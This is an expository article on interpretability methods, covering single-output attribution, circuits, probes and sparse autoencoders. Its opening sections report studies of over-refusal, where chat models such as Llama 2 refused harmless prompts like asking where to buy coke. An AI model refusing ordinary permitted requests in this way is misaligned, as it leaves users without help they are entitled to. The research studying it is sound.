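# Explaining single outputs and finding shared features in neural network interpretability

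## Why this output, and what such outputs share

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Some methods explain a single output, for instance by scoring how much each word of a prompt influenced the reply. Other methods look for features (properties that a network represents) or circuits (parts of a network that together produce a behaviour) that recur across many inputs, and use them to explain a whole class of outputs. The two kinds of method use much the same tools, and their results are easy to confuse.

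In 2023 the largest chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, refused to say where to buy a can of coke. It called the question "harmful and illegal" and declined to help anyone obtain drugs. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives this exchange as an example from its test suite of 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. With Meta's original standing instructions, the model refused 38% of these prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later model, Llama 3.3, refused only 5.4% of a similar set, wholly or in part.

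"Why did it refuse this?" is a question about a single output. The word "coke" is the obvious likely cause, and one can test this by replacing it with "lemonade". Yuan and colleagues automated the search for such words on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using three methods that score each word's contribution to a refusal. SHAP did best, with an accuracy of 0.82 in picking out the words that the researchers had marked beforehand as likely triggers, compared with 0.71 for masking words one at a time. These figures measure agreement with human expectations, which does not establish that the words caused the refusals. Better evidence comes from automatically rewriting the prompts to reduce the flagged words while keeping the intent, which raised compliance with harmless requests from 91.6% to 98.7%.

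An explanation of why a model generally refuses requests may not explain why it refused a particular one. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared a Llama 3.1 model's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals of harmless ones, such as a request to translate an alarming sentence. The refusals of harmful requests shared one internal direction, but what distinguished the mistaken refusals from ordinary replies varied with the task. The shared direction alone would therefore explain a good deal about why the model refuses, but rather little about why it refused to translate that sentence. The contrast may be less sharp in other models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied a wider range of refusals, including mistaken ones, and found a core of features that many kinds of refusal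 share, along with others specific to one kind.

Explaining one output also may not show what similar outputs share. "Coke" may fully account for Llama 2's refusal about soft drinks, but the model also refused to say where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had his office.

Researchers can also answer either question by studying the model's training. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a safety-training set and had another model remove the harmful part, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 variant refused under 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on the harmful originals mixed with ordinary harmless data, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of the versions that the researchers had reworded most heavily. Training had evidently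 linked refusal to the harmless wording as well as to the harm. This study traces a cause of the refusals to training, whereas most of the methods below examine what happens while the network runs.

### Inside a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. As the text passes through the layers, every token position keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions: one pair of its matrices determines which earlier positions it draws on, and another pair determines what it copies from them. The MLP block works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their output back to it,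 so that for a stream $x$ and the heads $h_1, h_2, \dots$ of one layer the attention step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_j h_j(x).$$

At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token that could come next. Because each component only adds to the stream, a head in an early layer can directly affect any later component, and researchers can split the vector at any point into the contributions of the components before it.

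The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), for example completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model dates from 2019 and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Performance is usually measured by the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

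A feature is a property that a network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the network's activations, which are the values the network computes on a given input. Single neurons make poor candidates for features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, mention a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

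A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer later heads away from that name, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers use ablation, which removes the component's contribution to see what changes. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but the rest of the network may not normally receive that value. Wang and colleagues instead substituted the component's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name belongs in this place but not which name it is. A known problem with ablation is that other components can compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated the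 name mover heads, other heads that normally do not copy the name began copying it, so the measured damage understated what the ablated heads had been doing.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the value from another, "corrupted" input, in which some detail differs and the right answer changes with it. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, write the resulting importance score for a connection $e$ as

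$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\Big[L\big(M(q \mid e \leftarrow e')\big) - L\big(M(q)\big)\Big],$$

where $M$ is the network, $q$ a prompt from the dataset $D$, $L$ a measure of performance such as the logit difference, and $e'$ the value that the connection carries on the corrupted prompt. A strongly negative score marks a connection on which performance depends.

Without the sum and the division, the formula gives the effect of $e$ on a single prompt. Much of the difference between explaining one completion and explaining a task is therefore whether one averages over prompts. Wu and Barez regard averaging as helpful because it dilutes connections that score highly only occasionally, and many such scores on single prompts are noise. That seems right for noise, but averaging would also dilute a connection that a few prompts really do depend on.

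Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. A common score subtracts the full network's performance on corrupted prompts from both the circuit's performance and the full network's performance on the original prompts, then divides the first result by the second. Suppose the full network's logit for "Mary" exceeds the alternative's by 4 on the original prompts and by 0 on the corrupted ones. A circuit that reaches a difference of 3 by itself has a faithfulness of (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75.

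The faithfulness score works well when averaged over a simple task but poorly on single prompts. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, Wu and Barez obtained a faithfulness of 2.15, which would mean the circuit recovered more than twice the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The full network had performed almost the same on the original question and the corrupted one, and dividing by that small difference inflated the score. Their replacement measures how far the circuit departs from the network in either direction, and this circuit scores zero on it.

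### Two choices

Smart and Kasirzadeh point out that an interpretability method has to specify both the phenomenon to be explained and the elements that explain it. The phenomenon may be one output or a class of outputs. The elements may be specific to one run, such as the tokens of the prompt or the signal that one head sent at one position, or they may be features and weights that recur across runs. The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

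| | Explained with items particular to a run | Explained with recurring features or weights |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Token heat map; per-prompt circuit | Attribution graph |
| A class of outputs | Per-prompt circuits sorted into groups | Task circuit |

A per-instance attribution explains one output on one input by assigning shares of responsibility to parts of the input or of the network. The simplest example is a token heat map, which colours each token of the prompt by its influence on the reply. A shared-feature explanation explains a class of outputs by a feature or circuit said to operate in all or most of them. One example is the IOI circuit, which is more precisely a task circuit because Wang and colleagues combined evidence from many sentences to find it.

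Per-prompt circuits are less tidy. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a single run of the network to trace which signals led each attention head to attend where it did. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting graph has on average 85 nodes and 154 connections. The heads are permanent parts of the network, but the graph belongs in the upper left of the table because its nodes are heads at particular token positions and it describes only what they did in that run. Franco and colleagues then sort many such graphs into clusters, which in GPT-2 small follow the order of the names. This describes a class of outputs without assuming that one mechanism produces them all.

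An attribution graph combines the two approaches by explaining the output on a single prompt in terms of features that researchers have identified across a large body of text.

The overlap between a per-prompt circuit and a task circuit can be measured. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, taking the top-scoring 10% of components each time, and defined the task circuit as the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each single circuit when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. The first figure makes the shared explanation look somewhat better than it is, because much of the overlap consists of MLP blocks that also appear in the circuits for quite different tasks. Still, the same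 model on the same prompts can look uniform or varied depending on the size of the components.

### Neighbouring distinctions

Surveys of the field usually divide explanations into local and global ones. Smart and Kasirzadeh define a local explanation as one that concerns an individual prediction or a specific group of predictions, and a global explanation as one that concerns the model's average behaviour across possible inputs. A task circuit fits neither definition well. The IOI circuit, for example, covers far more than one prediction but does not describe how GPT-2 small behaves on average. The labels also tend to conflate the two choices. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, separate the scope of an explanation from the mechanism it describes, but they classify all mechanistic interpretability as global, whereas Smart and Kasirzadeh hold that it extends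 both local and global explanation. Per-prompt circuits support Smart and Kasirzadeh's view, because they are mechanistic and each explains a single output.

The difference also doesn't depend on whether one looks at the input or inside the network. One can score attention heads on a single prompt or average the scores of words over thousands of prompts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that attribution to input features, training data and internal components has the same form: a function that scores the chosen items for a given output. The techniques are also largely the same (perturbing something, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation).

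Philosophers distinguish singular causal claims, such as that this spark started this fire, from general ones, such as that sparks start fires. Explaining a single output is similar to making a singular claim, since a per-instance attribution is often an attempt to name an actual cause, an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. But a shared-feature explanation requires more than a general causal claim, because the same thing inside the network must be at work each time. For example, Röttger and colleagues suggest that exaggerated refusals come from oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. This general claim might be true even if the network handled each of those words by a different internal route.

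*Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) is the most thorough criticism of the usual classifications. Søgaard examined ten of them and found each redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appear in more than one survey, and the surveys classify four of them differently. Søgaard redefines "local" and "global". A method is global if it fits some parameters to a sample of data, such as by training a small classifier to detect a concept in a network's activations. Otherwise it is local, however many inputs one applies it to.

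The definition is sharper than the alternatives, but not perfectly sharp. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Søgaard counts LIME as local even though it seems to fit parameters to a sample, presumably because the sample consists of variations on a single input.

The larger difficulty is that Søgaard classifies explanations as local or global by how researchers obtain them, which can separate explanations that make the same claim. A task circuit found by averaging patching scores would count as local because this method fits no parameters, but the same heads would count as global if researchers found them by training a mask over the network's components. The grid above puts both results in one cell because they make the same claim about the same class of outputs.

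Søgaard also concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful, because local methods read off quantities without trying to simulate anything. This is true of faithfulness in Søgaard's sense, the error of a fitted function, but a circuit found from a single prompt can be unfaithful even though no function was fitted. With a budget of 1,000 connections, the single-prompt IOI circuits that Wu and Barez first obtained recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 small's performance. Søgaard could reply that the scores were accurate and the mistake was to infer a circuit from them, but the inferred circuit is the explanation whose faithfulness is in question.

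The complaint about "local" and "global" still holds, because the terms have carried too many meanings to settle what a given explanation is about. The emphasis on samples also holds, and it matters most for attribution graphs. An attribution graph concerns one prompt, but its features come from training on a large sample. If that sample represented that kind of prompt poorly, the explanation of the output is worse.

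Søgaard is also right that one can always aggregate local results into statistics about a model, but those statistics support only limited conclusions. Averaging heat maps over a thousand refusals might show that "kill" and "bomb" score highly throughout, but it would not show whether the network uses the same feature to detect both words.

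## How a single output is attributed to its causes

The simplest way to find out what an input contributed to an output is to take it away. An early method in computer vision, Occlusion, covers part of an image with a grey square and records how far the prediction moves, as Zhang and colleagues describe. For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a replacement value $x'_i$ for its $i$-th part, the removal score is

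$$r_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i).$$

Suppose a network computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, so $x_1$ scores 6. Setting $x_2$ to zero does the same, so $x_2$ also scores 6. The scores sum to 12, twice the output.

Each score correctly measures what would happen to the output without that input. The scores are wrong only if read as shares of the output, because the output needs both inputs and each score counts the full loss. When either input alone would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that changing features one at a time misses their interactions. This matters for transformers because an attention head multiplies how strongly it attends to a position by what it copies from there.

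### Dividing up the difference

One could instead use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. At (2, 3), the gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Multiplying each by its input gives 6 and 6, the same double count as before. Gradients can also miss an input's effect when a function levels off. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

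This flat function is an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who proposed integrated gradients as the remedy. One picks a comparison input $x'$, called the baseline, travels in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

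With a baseline of (0, 0) for the product, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input (2, 3) is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which is $3\alpha$ and averages 1.5 along the path. Multiplying this average by the change in $x_1$, which is 2, gives $x_1$ a score of 3. The gradient for $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and $x_2$ changes by 3, so its score is also 3. The scores now sum to 6.

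Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so the scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted attributions to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same scores, however they are built. This requirement is reasonable for assigning credit to inputs, but it prevents input scores from distinguishing two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal routes. Matching heat maps are therefore not evidence that two networks have the same circuits.

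Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the output when the inputs in $S$ have their real values and the others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big].$$

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also gives an easier way to read this. The inputs are switched from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in random order, and each input's credit is the average change in the output when it is switched. With the baseline (0, 0), if $x_1$ is switched first, the output doesn't change, and switching $x_2$ then adds the whole 6. In the other order, switching $x_1$ adds the 6, so each input gets an average credit of 3.

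The two methods agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients attribute the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values attribute half to each input, because they are computed from mixtures of real and baseline values, and the output stays at zero until both inputs have their real values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", though they argued on formal grounds that integrated gradients were the natural choice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers new sets of conditions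 that only integrated gradients satisfy, though people can still disagree about which conditions to require.

Exact Shapley values take too much computation for a long prompt, because the number of subsets of inputs doubles with every added input. SHAP, the method that did best at picking out the trigger words for refusals, approximates these values.

Nothing in a multiplication divides the result between the factors, so no fact about the product makes shares of 3 and 3 correct. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that a model not designed to produce attributions may contain none to recover, in which case any scores are a rationalization. That seems right about the split, but it would be too strong as a claim about attribution in general, because the shares are a convention for summarising many facts about the function, such as that the output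 would be 0 if $x_1$ were 0.

### The comparison case

If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the output there is still 0, so the difference to divide is still 6. $x_1$ now increases only from 1 to 2, and its gradient again averages 1.5, so it gets 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. $x_2$ increases by 3, and its gradient rises from 1 to 2, averaging 1.5, so it gets 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. For this product, Shapley values give the same attributions as this method whenever both use the same baseline.

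| Comparison case | Removal scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Integrated gradients and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| (1, 0) | 3 and 6 | 1.5 and 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| (4, 0) | −6 and 6 | −3 and 9 |

All the rows are correct, and they share the same function, input, output and comparison output. "Why 6, when (0, 0) gives 0?" and "Why 6, when (1, 0) gives 0?" are different questions with different answers, and a reader can't tell which one a score answers unless the comparison case is reported too. In the earlier example of the can of coke, replacing "coke" with "lemonade" is a way to ask why the model refused this drink in particular, while blanking the word out makes the question vaguer.

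Sundararajan and colleagues thought that most networks have a natural neutral baseline, such as a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) instead treats the baseline as a decision about what counts as the absence of a feature, and regards the all-zero default as often pathological. Because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, however much the network relies on its being black. An average baseline can have the same problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that uses height and weight, where a person of average height and weight gets zero for both against an average baseline.

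It is usually better to choose a baseline that fits the question. To explain why a network classified a tissue slide as containing a tumour, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline, so the scores reflect what distinguishes the slide from tumour-free ones. In forecasting, the baseline might be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists these options and argues that an explicit baseline has the advantage of making the question clear.

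Another response is to use many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) surveys several such methods, including one that averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. For Shapley values, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the scores against a population are the average of the scores against each member. They differ from the scores against the average member, except in special cases such as linear models. If the population is (0, 0) and (2, 2), the product's scores are 3 and 3 against the first member and 0 and 2 against the second, so they average 1.5 and 2.5. The scores against the midpoint, (1, 1), are 2 and 3. Averaging makes the scores depend less on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the population.

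### What a score leaves open

The scores in the last two rows of the table explain how the output differs from the comparison case, but they don't predict what happens if $x_1$ goes up. At (2, 3), raising $x_1$ always raises the output by 3 per unit, yet $x_1$ scores 0 against (2, 0) and −3 against (4, 0). So a zero score doesn't mean that the input doesn't matter, and the sign of a score doesn't show whether raising the input would raise the output, although people commonly read scores in these ways.

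Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and, under mild smoothness conditions, integrated gradients. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

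The theorem assumes that the baseline, or at least some of the baseline population, lies outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in the way under test inside that neighbourhood and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

Given these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its score. For example, take a single input $x = 3$ with a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the score to be $f(3) - f(0)$. One model rises steadily from 0 at the baseline, passes 1 at $x = 3$ and keeps rising. Another rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at $x = 2$, then falls, passing 1 at $x = 3$. Both score 1, so the score does not indicate whether the output is rising or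 falling at $x = 3$.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user sees the score and has to decide between two local behaviours, say increasing and decreasing. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Any test based only on the score then satisfies

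$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is what one can achieve by flipping a coin and ignoring the score.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show that the networks people actually train are this awkward. For that the evidence is experimental. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, shifted individual features by up to 10% of their range to see what the output really did, and checked whether the scores would have predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, though on images nothing did. I would put less weight on the image results

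 because they concern single pixels, which rarely matter much by themselves.

Misreadings of this kind can affect medical research and people applying for loans. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that a criterion had no effect on survival. People refused a loan may likewise assume they should change the highest-scoring features. In one test in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), 22.2% of those refused could not have changed the decision by any available action, so any list of features would have misled them.

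The scores still support some inferences. They add up to the difference from the baseline. Both integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP give zero to an input that the function ignores, so a nonzero score shows that the function depends on that input somewhere, though not necessarily near $x$. However, a variant of Shapley values that fills in missing inputs according to their correlations can give a nonzero score to an input the model never uses. If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly.

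For very small changes, the gradient is provably reliable wherever it exists, but it may still reveal little about the function. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of functions made of flat steps, whose gradient is zero at almost every point whatever the steps look like.

For larger changes, the dependable method is to make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes. If the output never changes faster than $L$ times the input, then $n$ random shifts of size up to $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

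$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

without false alarms. With $L = 1$, shifts of up to 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs give a probability of 92%. For ten features shifted together, the number rises to roughly 20,000. Swapping one suspicious word in a prompt is therefore cheap, but testing combinations of words quickly becomes expensive, which is much of the reason that people still want scores.

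### Scoring connections for one prompt

The same methods work inside the network. Wu and Barez use them to find what they call query circuits, which are per-prompt circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Patching each connection in turn is a form of removal, and it is slow. One such method took about five hours on a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, where gradient methods took under ten seconds. Wu and Barez therefore estimate all the scores at once with integrated gradients:

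$$a_e \approx (e - e')^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\Big(M\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)\Big).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and corrupted prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the connection's values on each, and $m$ is the number of steps, usually 20. The sign is opposite to that in the patching formula, so a high score now marks a connection that supports the answer. To build a circuit of a given size, Wu and Barez keep the connections with the highest scores.

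The corrupted prompt is the baseline, and it affects the result as the baseline did for the product. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keep the options unchanged. The resulting circuit contains connections that relate the question to the options. An earlier benchmark instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that this mostly picks out connections that match labels.

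The same double counting also occurs here. The effect of corrupting two connections together can differ from the effects of corrupting each separately, so a set of connections that each score highly may work badly as a circuit.

Checking the circuit on one prompt requires a suitable measure. The usual faithfulness score is unstable here: besides the 2.15 mentioned earlier, Wu and Barez report a score of −1.57, for a question on which the network did well and the circuit did worse than the network had done on the corrupted prompt. Their replacement measure, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), is

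$$\mathrm{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\, 1\right),$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $q$ the prompt and $q'$ its corrupted version. In the earlier example, where the network's logit differences were 4 and 0, the circuit that reached 3 still scores 0.75. So does a circuit that reaches 5, which the usual measure would have given 1.25.

NDF lies between 0 and 1, so it can be averaged over questions. But it still has the same denominator, so a small deviation is enough to bring the score to zero when the two prompts give similar results. Random circuits score about 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so a score of zero does not correspond to chance there.

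### When a paraphrase gives the better circuit

The single-prompt IOI circuits recovered an average of under 50% of GPT-2 small's performance using 1,000 of its 32,491 connections. The task circuit recovers about 65% with the same number of connections, but the comparison is slightly loose because this figure is for the dataset as a whole. The single-prompt method does much worse on harder questions. For astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, it needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 connections in a small Llama 3.2 model to do better than randomly chosen connections.

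Wu and Barez noticed that when a prompt's own scores gave a poor circuit, the scores from a paraphrase sometimes gave a good one. Their Best-of-N method therefore generates nine paraphrases, computes connection scores for the original prompt and each paraphrase, and builds a circuit from each set of scores. It then tests all ten circuits on the original prompt and keeps the one with the highest NDF. On MMLU, circuits of 5,000 connections, 1.3% of the total, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. The single-prompt method needed about 200,000 connections, more than half the network, to do as well.

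A circuit found from a paraphrase can explain the original prompt better than the circuit found from the original prompt itself. The paraphrase only supplies a candidate circuit, which is then tested on the original prompt. If the network handles both prompts in much the same way, their scores are noisy estimates of similar quantities, and either set of scores may happen to select better connections.

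The best of ten attempts could look good by luck, so Wu and Barez also tried the best of ten random circuits. It stayed near 0.2 on the astronomy questions until the circuits exceeded 50,000 connections. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain how well the small circuits performed. Adding random noise to the original prompt's scores and keeping the best result also showed some promise, though less than paraphrasing. This suggests that the original scores were often roughly right, but small errors in them spoiled the selection.

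The circuits also share many connections. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the task circuit with six circuits found from the prompt and its paraphrases, each with 500 connections. All seven shared 66 connections, whereas even two random circuits of that size would share only about eight. Another 23 connections appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt. However, the IOI "paraphrases" were other sentences from the dataset, with different names and settings, rather than rewordings of the prompt.

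In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. Because these effects were computed exactly, the variation is real and not estimation noise. With a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

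These figures give a rough idea of when averaging helps. Suppose a connection's estimated score on a prompt is its average effect, plus a real deviation for that prompt with variance $\sigma_d^2$, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The prompt's own estimate then has an error variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If one uses the average over $n$ other prompts instead, the error variance is

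$$\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}.$$

If the average effect is set to 1, the findings of Méloux and colleagues suggest that $\sigma_d^2$ is about 0.25 and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is at least 0.75. Averaging over ten other prompts would then give an error variance of about 0.35, less than half that of the prompt's own estimate. So an average over other prompts can be more accurate than the prompt's own estimate, even for the effect on that prompt. Adding more prompts would not bring the error variance below 0.25, because the average leaves out whatever is specific to that prompt.

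Wu and Barez found that averaging over a prompt and its nine paraphrases did no better than using the prompt alone. They suggest that averaging may have played down connections that mattered only for the original wording. Another possibility is that the estimates share much of their error, since each one scores connections individually and ignores how they combine. Averaging can't remove shared error, but Best-of-N partly avoids it by testing whole circuits.

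Averaging over a larger dataset also leaves the choice of connections unstable. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts and rebuilt the task circuit each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the connections found in either one.

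## How features and circuits shared across inputs are found

Researchers who average over prompts usually want to find a part of the network that does the same job on each prompt, as well as to get a steadier estimate. Much of this work goes back to a 2020 article on image classifiers, in which Chris Olah and colleagues made three claims they called speculative: that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form in different networks. The last claim became known as universality. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists later findings that support it, such as similar IOI circuits in language models of different sizes.

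When researchers choose a method, they often assume that a network uses the same feature or circuit on different inputs. This assumption is separate from universality, which is a claim about different networks.

### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest method needs only two sets of prompts. To find a refusal direction, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 harmful prompts and 450 harmless ones. One runs the model on each prompt, records the residual stream at the last token, averages within each set and subtracts:

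$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Dividing this vector by its length gives the direction. The dot product of the direction with a new prompt's activation measures how far that activation lies towards the harmful side.

A linear probe is also a direction $w$ that scores an activation $h$ by $w^\top h$, but $w$ is chosen to separate the two sets as well as possible, for instance by logistic regression. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$, as a simple alternative for telling true statements from false ones. The two methods can give quite different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that if both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best probe is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. Suppose the means differ by 1 in each of two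 uncorrelated coordinates, and the variance is 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The difference of means is (1, 1), but the best probe is proportional to (0.25, 1), because it gives less weight to the noisier first coordinate.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read. It calls the difference of means a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. Sadeghi and Becker searched three models for the directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment, and for those that best change the model's behaviour when added to its activations. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that best changed behaviour lay closer to the difference of means. A probe can therefore detect a concept very accurately without being the direction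 on which the behaviour mainly depends.

Averaging makes sense if harmful prompts all shift the activations in roughly the same way. The usual check, scoring held-out prompts along the direction, is a weak test of that assumption. Suppose harmless prompts have activations at (0, 0), half of the harmful ones at (1, 0) and the other half at (0, 1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5). Every harmful prompt scores about 0.71 on the normalised direction and every harmless one scores 0, so the direction separates new prompts perfectly, even though no harmful prompt shifts the activations in that direction.

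A more direct test examines each shift individually. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) measures the cosine between the change in one example's activation when a single concept changes and the average change for the other examples. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way. In the example above, the average cosine would be about 0.71. The same measure can compare one group of inputs with another, and the two halves of the inputs in that example would have a cosine of 0.

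*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives that, in linear networks, a probe for shape trained on red objects works on blue ones to the extent that the shape directions for the two colours align. If the directions are opposite, the probe gets the blue objects wrong. But example-by-example tests require matched inputs, which two unrelated sets of 450 prompts don't provide.

### Sparse autoencoders

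Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so unlike a difference of means, they can find concepts for which no one has collected examples. They are used because networks are thought to store more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions arranged in a pentagon. These directions overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others, but this does little harm if features rarely occur together.

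A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo this packing. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, an activation $x$ becomes a list of feature activations $c$, from which the autoencoder rebuilds $x$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top c.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $M$ is one feature's direction, and the rows together form a dictionary, which usually has more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Training minimises

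$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_j |c_j|.$$

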